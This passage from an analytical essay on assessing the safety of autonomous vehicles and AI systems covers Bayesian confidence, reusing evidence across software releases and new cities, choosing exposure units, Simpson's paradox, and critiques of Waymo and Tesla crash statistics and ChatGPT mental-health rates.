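Treating all miles alike can have the same effect. Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises models that give a car a single failure rate. According to Salako and Muhammad, he compared such a model with one that distinguishes between the car's modes of operation, and the single-rate model was not always the more cautious, even with the worst prior. They reply that it would always have been more cautious if it had included the modes. This is true,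 but the assessor must still find out which distinctions matter.

The assumption that each classification is independent of the next is another weak point. Salako and Muhammad recalculated their results for an assessor who isn't sure of it. As the record without failures grew, confidence first rose but eventually fell towards zero. A very long perfect run can mean that the system is reliable, or that it has spent a long time in easy conditions. The more the assessor doubts independence, the sooner the second explanation outweighs the first. A developer who only adds more miles from the same easy streets could therefore weaken its argument for reliability.

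### What exposure adds to a safety case

A prior of 90% is only as credible as the records that support it, and those records belong in a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Britain's defence research laboratory. Each case starts with a claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Side claims explain why each step is valid. For a learned sensor, one branch covers how engineers developed and verified it, and another covers real and simulated trials.

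In the worked example, the main claim would be that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One branch would use the verification of the safety subsystem, the simulation results and the experts' reasoning to support the 90% confidence in the goal. Another would show that the fleet drove 76 million miles without a death. The theorem would connect the two, and a side claim would have to defend its assumptions, including that the software and the operational profile stayed the same. The 76 million miles could not include any that the experts had already used to arrive at 90%.

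Bloomfield and colleagues also ask assessors to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Their examples include an overlooked hazard, personal bias and testing that covered too little. An assessor can answer a defeater with further evidence or lower their confidence in the claim to allow for it. They call how to calculate this reduction "very much a research topic", and in many cases the judgement will be qualitative.

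Road miles test this whole structure at once, including for any common hazard that the experts overlooked. In the worked example, the case can support 95% confidence after 76 million miles without a death and 99% after 244 million, but a single death would remove most of that confidence. However, no number of death-free miles can support a claim stricter than the goal in the prior.

This suggests releasing a system in stages. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference in a safety argument, along with monitoring after deployment and restrictions that developers may relax as confidence grows. Salako and Muhammad point to related work in which each period of safe operation justifies another limited period. The fleet stays small while the reliability claim depends mostly on the prior, so fewer people are at risk if the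 prior is wrong. Some of the evidence can still be used when conditions change, but it often counts for much less. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 scenarios without failure in the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new ones.

Safety cases for the most advanced AI models do not yet provide a defensible value for the prior confidence that the theorem needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to a safety case about the misuse of such a model for cyberattacks. According to the paper, the method should give useful comparative judgements, even if these cannot be turned into a probability that the main claim is true. A developer might learn that one safety case is stronger than another, which could help it decide whether to release a model. But without a value for the prior confidence,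 it cannot calculate how much testing the safety case replaces.

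## Does experience with an earlier version count for the current one?

The calculations so far assume a system that never changes, but developers keep changing it. A release is one fixed version of a system's software or model, and a long record combines data from many releases, most no longer in use. The conditions of use also change, as when a taxi service expands to new cities or a chatbot attracts different users. A failure rate calculated from the whole record is an average over this history, and the current system may be better or worse than that average.

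Suppose a fleet drove 100 million miles on older releases and had 60 injury crashes, a rate of 0.6 per million miles. The newest release has driven 5 million miles and had nine, a rate of 1.8. Pooling everything gives 69 crashes in 105 million miles, a rate of 0.66 with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.80. The pooled rate is close to the old one, even though the newest release has crashed three times as often. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because a release with the old rate would have nine or more crashes in 5 million miles only about one time in 260. Taken alone, the nine crashes are hard to reconcile with any rate below 0.94, so the pooled upper bound is lower than any plausible rate for the newest release.

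Pooling can also hide an improvement. The Waymo data used earlier covered 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles. The crash types on Waymo's safety page add up to 79 airbag crashes in 271.3 million miles through June 2026, so the later 200 million miles had about 45, or 0.22 per million miles. That is less than half the earlier rate of 0.48. Better software may not explain the whole drop, because the mix of cities changed and Waymo sometimes revises its methods. But the pooled rate of 0.29 probably makes Waymo's recent releases look worse than they are.

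### Why Waymo pools its releases

Waymo says it pools its miles because dividing them into smaller portions would reduce statistical power. It also cites a precedent in vehicle research, where the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the PARTS consortium often combine several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo adds that its mileage has grown so much that recent driving makes up most of the record.

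The argument about statistical power is right for deaths, because measuring a release's death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles. It is much weaker for injuries. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. For a release with Waymo's average rate, 2 million miles of driving would have about an 85% chance of showing that it beats the benchmark. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, so a release in use across the fleet could cover that distance quickly. For serious injuries, a release would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it beats the benchmark of 0.21 per million miles.

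However, a release can be much safer than human drivers and still be less safe than the one it replaced. Waymo would need about 14 million miles on the new release to have an 80% chance of detecting that the injury rate has doubled. If the next update arrives before then, the deterioration will probably not be detectable from the crash count.

The precedent supports pooling data across versions to estimate the average effect a technology has had on road safety. Studies of emergency braking do this, and Waymo says its own research does the same for its cars. A city needs this average to know whether driverless taxis have reduced injuries, but a passenger is more interested in the safety of the version that will drive them.

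Waymo judges whether a new release is ready in a separate review of vehicle architecture, driving behaviour and operations. Each approval is one chance to miss a fault, so a hundred million miles on one good release are evidence of only one correct approval. If the crash record is used to check that review, it is therefore more natural to count exposure in releases than in miles.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,800 cars after some had tried to drive through freeway construction sites. Its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of that month. The problem didn't affect the pooled injury crash rate, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Even if it had caused ten injury crashes on surface streets, the rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. The update that followed was meant to make the cars safer, but they drove into a closed construction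 zone again in November.

### Starting from zero

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets a much stricter rule. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the standard accepts past operation as "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under this rule, a car company could count only the miles its current release had driven in the conditions its claim covers. Les Chambers took the same position in the mailing-list debate.

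The statistical reasoning behind the rule is sound, because miles driven by the old software are not a sample of how the new software behaves. Salako and colleagues accept this but think it reasonable to call the rule too harsh. They write that a small change can make a system radically less reliable, but that this is rare, so the old record is less relevant but still relevant. The main difficulty is deciding how much to discount it.

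Discarding the earlier record also has a drawback, because an upper bound based only on the new release's miles can be far above the true crash rate. In the example above, a new release with the same true rate as the old ones would typically have three crashes in its first 5 million miles. Its upper bound would then be 1.55 crashes per million miles, more than two and a half times its true rate.

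Other rules allow a comparison with the previous system. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that nobody appeared to have defined such notions mathematically. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* adds that these rules don't specify how much weight a judgement of equivalence should carry once new evidence comes in. In practice, assessors often give the old record either full credit or none.

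A safety case can also cover the change itself. Bloomfield and colleagues have a separate template for systems that change over time, in which the developer has to argue that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. This argument can give an assessor grounds for trusting an update before it has driven any miles, but it doesn't establish how many of the earlier version's miles count for the update.

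### Extrapolating an improving record

If a system's failure rate has been falling, its developer may want credit for the trend. Reliability growth models fit a curve to past failures and use it to estimate the present rate and predict future ones. A simple example is the power-law model, in which the expected number of failures after $n$ miles is

$$N(n) = a\,n^b$$

If $b$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $b$ is below 1, the rate is falling. The current rate is the slope of the curve, which equals $b$ times the pooled rate $N(n)/n$. For Waymo's airbag crashes, the two totals give

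$$b = \frac{\ln(79/34)}{\ln(271.3/71.1)} \approx 0.63$$

The estimated current rate is therefore 0.18 airbag crashes per million miles, compared with a pooled rate of 0.29. The model predicts about 43 airbag crashes over the next 271.3 million miles, while the pooled rate implies 79.

This prediction assumes that the improvement will continue along the same curve, which requires developers to keep finding and repairing faults without introducing worse ones. With $b$ below 1, the curve can only go down, so it cannot represent a release that makes the cars more dangerous. It also falls towards zero, which even perfect software couldn't achieve in traffic. A power law can be fitted exactly to any two totals, so the fit to Waymo's data is no evidence for the model. A proper test would fit the model to the early part of a more detailed record and compare its predictions with the later part.

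Zhao and colleagues applied reliability growth models to disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the software. They used past disengagements to predict the future number per mile. They consider such predictions valuable for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. A company can use them to decide how many test drivers it will need next year. A safety decision depends on much rarer events and on the next release in particular, and a model that predicted disengagements well for earlier releases may not do so for the next one.

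### Giving the old record partial credit

Littlewood and colleagues worked out how to carry over part of the record when the new system is probably, but not certainly, at least as good as the old one, such as when a nuclear plant replaces its protection system with a new one for the same job. The assessor states how confident they are in the old system and how confident they are that the new one is no worse. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the most pessimistic result compatible with both statements.

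In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that it always fails. This probability drops to 0.5% after ten tests without failure, and to 0.104% after 1,000. More testing can't bring it below 0.1%, the bound the assessor stated for the old system.

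Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using what is known about the old system as the prior for the new one. The resulting estimate can be too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in ten. The new system is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails on one demand in a hundred. If the new system passes 50 tests, the old system's prior gives an expected failure probability of 0.05%, but the correct figure is 0.38%, about seven times as high. A system that fails one time in ten would almost certainly fail at least one of the 50 tests, but one that fails one time in a hundred has a 61% chance of passing them all.

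Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to cars. Let $n_A$ be the miles driven by the old release and $n_B$ those driven by the new one, all without a death. The human death rate is $p$, and the engineering goal $\epsilon$ is a hundred times lower. The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the old release meets the goal, and confidence $\phi$ that the new release is no worse than the old one. The worst prior then allows three possibilities, which have approximately these weights after the driving:

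- Both releases just meet the goal: $(\phi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)}$
- Both are slightly worse than human drivers: $(1-\theta)\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)}$
- The old release is almost perfect, but the new one is slightly worse than human drivers: $(1-\phi)\,e^{-p\,n_B}$

The guaranteed confidence that the new release is at least as safe as human drivers equals the first weight divided by the sum of all three. The table shows how many miles the new release must drive without a death to reach 95% confidence, if $\theta$ is 90%.

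| Confidence that the new release is no worse | No old miles | 69 million old miles | 275 million old miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | none | none |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | none |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 162 million |

Zhao and colleagues calculate the middle column, though they give the last figure as around 170 million. They note an apparent paradox: the old release needed only 69 million miles to support the claim, while the new one needs far more, even though the assessor is 80% confident that it is no worse. This happens because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that the old release met the goal, but has only this weaker comparison for the new one.

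With 80% confidence, the old record therefore helps little. However long it is, it can only reduce the new release's requirement from 194 million miles to about 161 million. The weight of the third possibility in the formula doesn't depend on $n_A$, so no amount of driving with the old release can reduce the doubt about whether the update broke something.

Extremely long records even become harmful, because they suggest that the old release was almost perfect, and the assessor has never ruled out that the new one is bad in exactly that case. After 100 billion old miles without a death, an assessor with 99% confidence in the comparison would need about 870 million new ones. Salako and colleagues tried several stronger ways of stating that a new version is an improvement, but extremely long records eventually became harmful under all of them. No fleet has driven anywhere near 100 billion miles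 without a driver, so for now this matters less than how much doubt the assessor has about the update.

### How sure can a developer be that an update is no worse?

Salako and colleagues describe several grounds for confidence that a new version is at least as safe as the old one. The most persuasive is that the new version only adds an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. If the monitor can only make the system safer, the new version will fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Removing a known fault is also a good reason, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so confidence should depend on how often similar repairs have made things worse. Better development methods provide less direct support, because a good process can still produce an unusually bad system.

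Retraining a neural network fits none of these descriptions well. It can change the car's behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault, so engineers cannot assume that the new version will fail only where the old one did. Tests before release can find some of the new faults, but confidence in the new version then depends on how good those tests are.

A company could use its record of past updates to estimate how confident it should be in a new one, but the record would have to be very long. By the rule of three, supporting 99% confidence would take about 300 comparable updates, none of which had made the system worse. To have an 80% chance of noticing if an update had doubled the injury rate, the company would need about 14 million miles per update at Waymo's crash rate, or roughly 4 billion miles across all 300. A company that claims 99% confidence in a routine update is therefore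 relying mainly on engineering judgement.

### New cities and new seasons

The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same and the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives the example of a car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving, so the assessor starts with 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor has 84% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises this to 90%, and further winter driving adds less and less.

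Going from 14% and 9% to 90% confidence is a judgement, because a car might still handle some summer situations badly. The paper also keeps the software fixed and leaves updates for future work. Companies that expand often change the software and the operating conditions at the same time.

Waymo's crash rates by city show how hard it is to predict the effect of moving a system to a new city. Its cars have 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmarks for these cities are 1.95, 6.71 and 2.49. The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, but Waymo's is only 20% higher. In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate is 54% higher than in Phoenix, while the human rate is only 28% higher. Some of this variation may reflect different releases, since Waymo's miles were spread differently over time in each city.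 Even so, an assessor who had used human crash rates to predict Waymo's would have greatly overestimated its rate in San Francisco.

Applying the old record to freeways and snow is harder still, because it requires a reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse, and a record from snow-free city streets doesn't provide one.

### Expanding in small steps

When an earlier version's record provides little evidence about the current one, a developer can still expand operation in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation during which the probability of a mishap stays below an agreed limit, and it grows with each period without a mishap.

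They use conservative Bayesian inference, but Littlewood and Strigini's flat-prior formula gives a simple illustration. It gives a 90% chance of no mishap over a further period a ninth as long as the mishap-free record so far. If 100 cars have run for nine months without a mishap, a regulator that accepts a 10% risk could let them run for one more month. If the company triples the fleet, the cars will do that month's worth of driving in ten days, and the permission will run out then.

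After seven such steps without a mishap, the total exposure has roughly doubled. But the chance of getting through all seven is slightly below one half, because each step carries a 10% risk. Expanding in steps gives the regulator regular opportunities to stop, though it doesn't make the driving safer.

Bishop and colleagues contrast passenger cars sold to millions of people with vehicles that do limited tasks in protected places, such as a heavy truck in an open-cast mine. The mine truck is easier to assess, partly because its developers are under less pressure to keep changing it. They model the probability of a mishap as constant from one trip to the next, so a company that updates the software halfway through expanding operations must either restart the count or justify how much of the earlier count applies to the new release.

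## What should failures be divided by?

Kalra and Paddock divided deaths by miles, Butler and Finelli used hours of operation, and Bishop and colleagues used trips. Each unit suits some failures better than others. A good denominator counts the opportunities for a given failure, so if it doubles and nothing else changes, the expected number of failures doubles.

Suppose two taxi fleets each drive a million miles, and each lets out one passenger in 10,000 at a dangerous spot. The first fleet makes 100,000 trips of ten miles and has ten incidents. The second makes 500,000 trips of two miles and has 50. The second fleet has five times as many incidents per mile, although its passengers face the same risk on each trip. Trips are the right unit here because every trip ends with one drop-off, regardless of its length.

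| Unit | A failure it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Hitting another vehicle | A moving car keeps meeting traffic |
| Hours | An overheating computer | Heat builds up even when the car stands still |
| Trips | Letting a passenger out into a cycle lane | Each trip has one drop-off |
| Decisions | Not yielding at a pedestrian crossing | The car can fail only where someone wants to cross |
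| Users | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | It develops in one person over many conversations |
| Messages | A false answer to a factual question | Each question is a new chance of error |
| Installed sites | An update that shuts down a hospital's records | A faulty update stops large and small hospitals alike |

Decisions are often the most exact unit to divide failures by, but somebody has to define and count them. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data for European regulators, reports 6,974 tests at roundabouts in European cities. Tesla's driver-assistance system passed 98.9% of them, so it failed about 77. A failure rate per mile would have depended mainly on how many roundabouts were on the route.

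### Worse on every road but better on average

Even a suitable unit of exposure can give a misleading failure rate if some units are more dangerous than others. In this invented example, a self-driving system and human drivers each cover 100 million miles.

| | Highway miles | Highway crashes | City miles | City crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 million | 50 | 50 million | 200 | 250 |
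| System | 90 million | 108 | 10 million | 50 | 158 |

On highways, the system has 1.2 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 1.0. In the city, it has 5.0 and they have 4.0. The system's crash rate is therefore 20% higher on highways and 25% higher in the city, but its overall rate is 37% lower because it does most of its driving on highways, where crashes are less frequent. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

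The simplest remedy is to compare each road type separately. If we need a single figure, we can apply the system's rates to human drivers' mix of roads. Half the miles at 1.2 and half at 5.0 give 3.1 crashes per million miles, which is 24% higher than the human rate of 2.5.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In 2022, the United States had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes, involving 10,528,849 vehicles. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Only the crashed-vehicle rate is a suitable benchmark for a company's fleet.

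If ten cars each drive 100,000 miles and two of them collide with each other, there is one crash per million miles but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company reports a crashed-vehicle rate, because it counts every crash involving one of its cars, even if the other car belongs to someone else, and divides by the miles of its own cars only. Compared with the benchmark of 1.9, which counts each crash once, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 78% worse than human drivers. Waymo avoids this mistake by using crashed-vehicle rates for its human benchmarks.

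### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch and be ready to take over. In 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of the company, reports that by November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

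Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision sets off neither but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it.

Miles per collision are harder to compare than collisions per mile. If a car drives 5 million miles on a road with one collision per 5 million miles, and another 5 million on a road with one per million, it will have six collisions on average. That is one per 1.7 million miles, but averaging the two roads' figures gives 3 million. A fleet without any collisions has no miles-per-collision figure.

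Whether a rate is given as miles per collision or collisions per mile also affects how large a benefit looks. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives a third figure from the company, one major collision per 2.2 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In miles per collision, these cars are only a third of the way from the US average to FSD. In collisions per million miles, the figures are 1.52 for the US average, 0.45 for manual Teslas and 0.19 for FSD, so four-fifths of the advertised gap between the average driver and FSD is already present when Teslas are driven manually.

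Koopman made this objection to Tesla's November 2025 safety report in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. The average US car is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety features that new cars have, so he wanted to compare Teslas with FSD on to Teslas with FSD off. For highways, that comparison reduced the claimed advantage from a factor of 5.9 to 1.8. Tesla largely accepts the point. It describes the comparison with its own manually driven cars as the most direct and statistically valid one, and says the comparison with the US average only reinforces the conclusion.

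The US average also uses a different crash threshold. Tesla takes it from a government sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and counts every vehicle involved. Crashed vehicles are the right unit, but a car can need towing without an airbag deploying, and the other car in the same crash may have been driven away. Tesla says the sample is the closest match in severity among the government's data. Teslas without active safety features have one major collision per 855,000 miles, a rate 23% lower than the US average. Differences in thresholds, drivers and roads may each explain part of that gap.

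Tesla has no separate US benchmark for minor collisions, so it assumes that other cars have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as its own manually driven fleet. It also uses that fleet to estimate how the US collision rate differs between highways and other roads. Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions may raise or lower its estimate of the US average.

The benchmark has also changed. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), FSD had one major collision per 5.11 million miles in November 2025, and the US average was one per 698,781 miles. The ratio between them was 7.3, and it rose to 8.0 with the later figures of 5.3 million and 660,000. More than half of that increase came from the drop in the US average.

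The European data allow a fairer test because they compare Teslas with other Teslas on four types of road. They cover major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars have active safety features.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
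| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

FSD has a lower collision rate than manual driving on all four road types. But the overall difference of 61% overstates its advantage, because a larger share of FSD miles are on highways. If FSD had the same road mix as manual driving, its rate would be 0.262 collisions per million miles, 48% lower than the manual rate.

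The road mix also changes over time. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 one. It interprets the recent decline in miles per collision as a sign of worsening safety. At the rates in the table, the change in road mix would raise the overall collision rate by about 7% even if FSD were as safe as before on every road.

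Some differences between FSD and manual driving remain within each road type. Tesla says it cannot control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers may switch FSD on mainly when driving is easy, and Koopman mentions reports that the system turns itself off in sun glare. The FSD figures also come only from cars with Hardware 4, the computer Tesla wants to use in Europe, but Tesla's definition of the manual group has no such restriction. Koopman also objects to the five-second window because surprised drivers can take much longer to react. US crash-reporting rules use a 30-second window.

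The European data separate four road types, so they deserve more credit than the November 2025 report, which separated only highways from other roads. Koopman concluded that the report tells us "nothing useful about the practical safety of FSD". If FSD had no benefit, the manual miles on each of the four European road types would have to be about twice as dangerous as the FSD miles on average, for reasons unrelated to FSD. Weather, darkness and different drivers could explain some of the difference, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it on all four road types. Tesla still overstates the evidence when it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" on its safety page. In its submission to the European regulators, it describes the same kind of comparison as an observational association and not a causal estimate.

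### What the human supervisor contributes

All of these FSD miles had a driver who could intervene, so the collision rate is for the software and the driver together. Tesla argues that this is the right thing to measure, because judging FSD only by how well it drives would overlook driver monitoring, warnings and the driver's ability to take over. That is reasonable for a product that a driver must supervise, but the figures don't show how safe the car would be on its own.

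In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall and colleagues (2020) studied 6.1 million test miles driven by Waymo's cars with trained operators on board. When an operator had taken over, engineers simulated what the car would have done without help. They estimated that the operators prevented 62% of crashes, so the cars alone would have had about 2.6 times as many.

If Tesla's customers prevented the same share, FSD alone would have 0.69 major collisions per million miles on the same mix of roads as manual driving, 36% more than manually driven Teslas. This is only an illustration, because Waymo's operators were trained, its cars ran different software, and a contact in a simulation is usually less serious than an airbag crash. But it shows that a supervised system can have half the collision rate of manual driving even if its software would have a higher rate than manual driving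 without supervision.

Electrek reports that in January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving. Such data can help train the software, but Tesla cannot derive a driverless crash rate from supervised miles, however many it collects, without also knowing how often drivers prevented a crash.

### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

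Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025, attracted the opposite claim. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its count from Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation. Fortune (2026) divided the 14 crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles to get one crash per 57,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, credited the estimate to Electrek.

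Journalists compared this rate with two benchmarks. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) used Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which made the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. TechSpot, writing when there had been nine crashes, used one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. The later rate of one crash per 57,000 miles is nearly nine times as high as that benchmark.

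The second comparison mixes units. Tesla reports each crash that one of its vehicles is in, but the 500,000-mile figure counts each crash once, however many vehicles are involved. In the 2022 data, a vehicle was in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. By that benchmark, the robotaxis' crash rate is about five times as high.

TechSpot also gives a benchmark adjusted for unreported crashes, one crash per 200,000 miles, which converts to about 113,000 miles per crashed vehicle. The robotaxis' crash rate is only twice that benchmark.

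Even this comparison doesn't fully match the reporting thresholds. Tesla has to report contacts that cause any property damage. Waymo, which is subject to the same order, finds that 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles by less than 1 mph. If the same were true of Tesla, about six of the 14 crashes would have been contacts of this kind, which few human drivers would report. The mismatch is worse in the comparison with 229,000 miles, because Tesla counts minor collisions there only from a speed change of 8 km/h, or about 5 mph.

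With only fourteen crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is wide, running from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Chance therefore cannot plausibly explain the gap between this rate and one per 300,000 miles, but the interval only just excludes the adjusted benchmark of one per 113,000.

The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, and journalists extrapolated from that figure. Paid miles exclude driving without passengers, when the cars can also crash. If the true total were 50% higher than the journalists' estimate, there would have been one crash per 86,000 miles.

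These corrections all favour Tesla. However, the employees who rode in the cars as safety monitors may have prevented some crashes, so the software alone might have done worse. The early record suggests that the robotaxis had more minor contacts per mile than human drivers, but not nine times as many. It covers too little driving for us to conclude much about serious injuries.

### Three million driverless miles

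Tesla has since published figures for robotaxis without an employee on board. In July 2026, the company claimed more than 380,000 such miles with zero "notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). The claim gives a denominator, but without a definition of "notable" it is unclear what counts as a failure. Even zero airbag crashes would have been unremarkable over that distance, since by Tesla's later estimate human drivers would have caused only about 0.5.

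The October report is more informative. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* describes 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Tesla reports that its robotaxis injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

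If Tesla's estimates are right, a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had only about a 2% chance of having no airbag crashes, so their absence is reasonable evidence of a lower rate. The same fleet would have had a 59% chance of having no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, so the absence of those collisions is almost no evidence of a lower rate. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain, and over that distance human drivers would have caused, on average, about a third of an injury crash.

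The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla mentions an excluded case in which a vehicle hit an SUV, pushing it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and sending a person to hospital. The comparison is fair only if the 9.1 expected crashes exclude similar cases. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, and its rate of 0.67 per million miles would mean about two injury crashes over 3.1 million miles.

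The crash reports to NHTSA can't simply be divided by this mileage, because the reports include crashes with safety monitors in the car and the mileage excludes all driving with monitors. The mileage also leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area because safety drivers are mandatory there, as TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* explains. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports 43 robotaxi reports by November 2026, up from 22 in July. Dividing 3.1 million miles by 43 would therefore give a wrong figure of one crash per 72,000 miles.

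Subtracting the 14 early crashes leaves 29, some of which still involved cars with monitors. If all 29 had been driverless, the rate would have been about one crash per 107,000 miles, close to the adjusted human benchmark. This is rough because the reports and the mileage don't cover exactly the same dates. Most of the contacts were very gentle, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives a maximum of 29 mph.

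AutoGuide also found four crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, with a test driver in the car. They appear in a separate NHTSA file for driver-assistance systems. Two caused minor injuries, and a third happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla has redacted the descriptions, so the public can't tell who was at fault. These crashes don't belong in a driverless crash rate, but a claim about the Cybercab's overall safety would have to include them, along with the miles driven with test drivers in the car.

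Driverless miles can include some driven by a remote human operator. Of 36 robotaxi crashes reported by October, five happened after a remote operator had taken control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The natural denominator for those five is the number of remote takeovers, or the distance driven under remote control, but Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators step in. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would mean the procedure is dangerous, while five in 50,000 would be much less alarming.

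### Users and messages

For chatbots, the choice is usually between users and messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both for three mental-health problems.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

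The user rate is seven times the message rate for psychosis or mania, and five times the message rate for emotional reliance. The two suicide rates are not directly comparable, because the user rate includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

A user counts as affected after a single message with such signs, no matter how many ordinary messages they also send that week. If $u$ is the share of users affected, $q$ the share of messages and $M$ the average number of messages per user, an affected user sends on average

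$$\frac{qM}{u}$$

messages with such signs. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, someone with possible signs of psychosis or mania would send about ten that show them. The published percentages are heavily rounded, so the true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 4 to 15.

The user rate is more useful for estimating how many people may need help. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's user base at more than 800 million at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people a week. Over a month, more users would show such signs at least once, and the percentage would probably be higher. The message rate is better for planning work that grows with traffic, such as reviewing messages.

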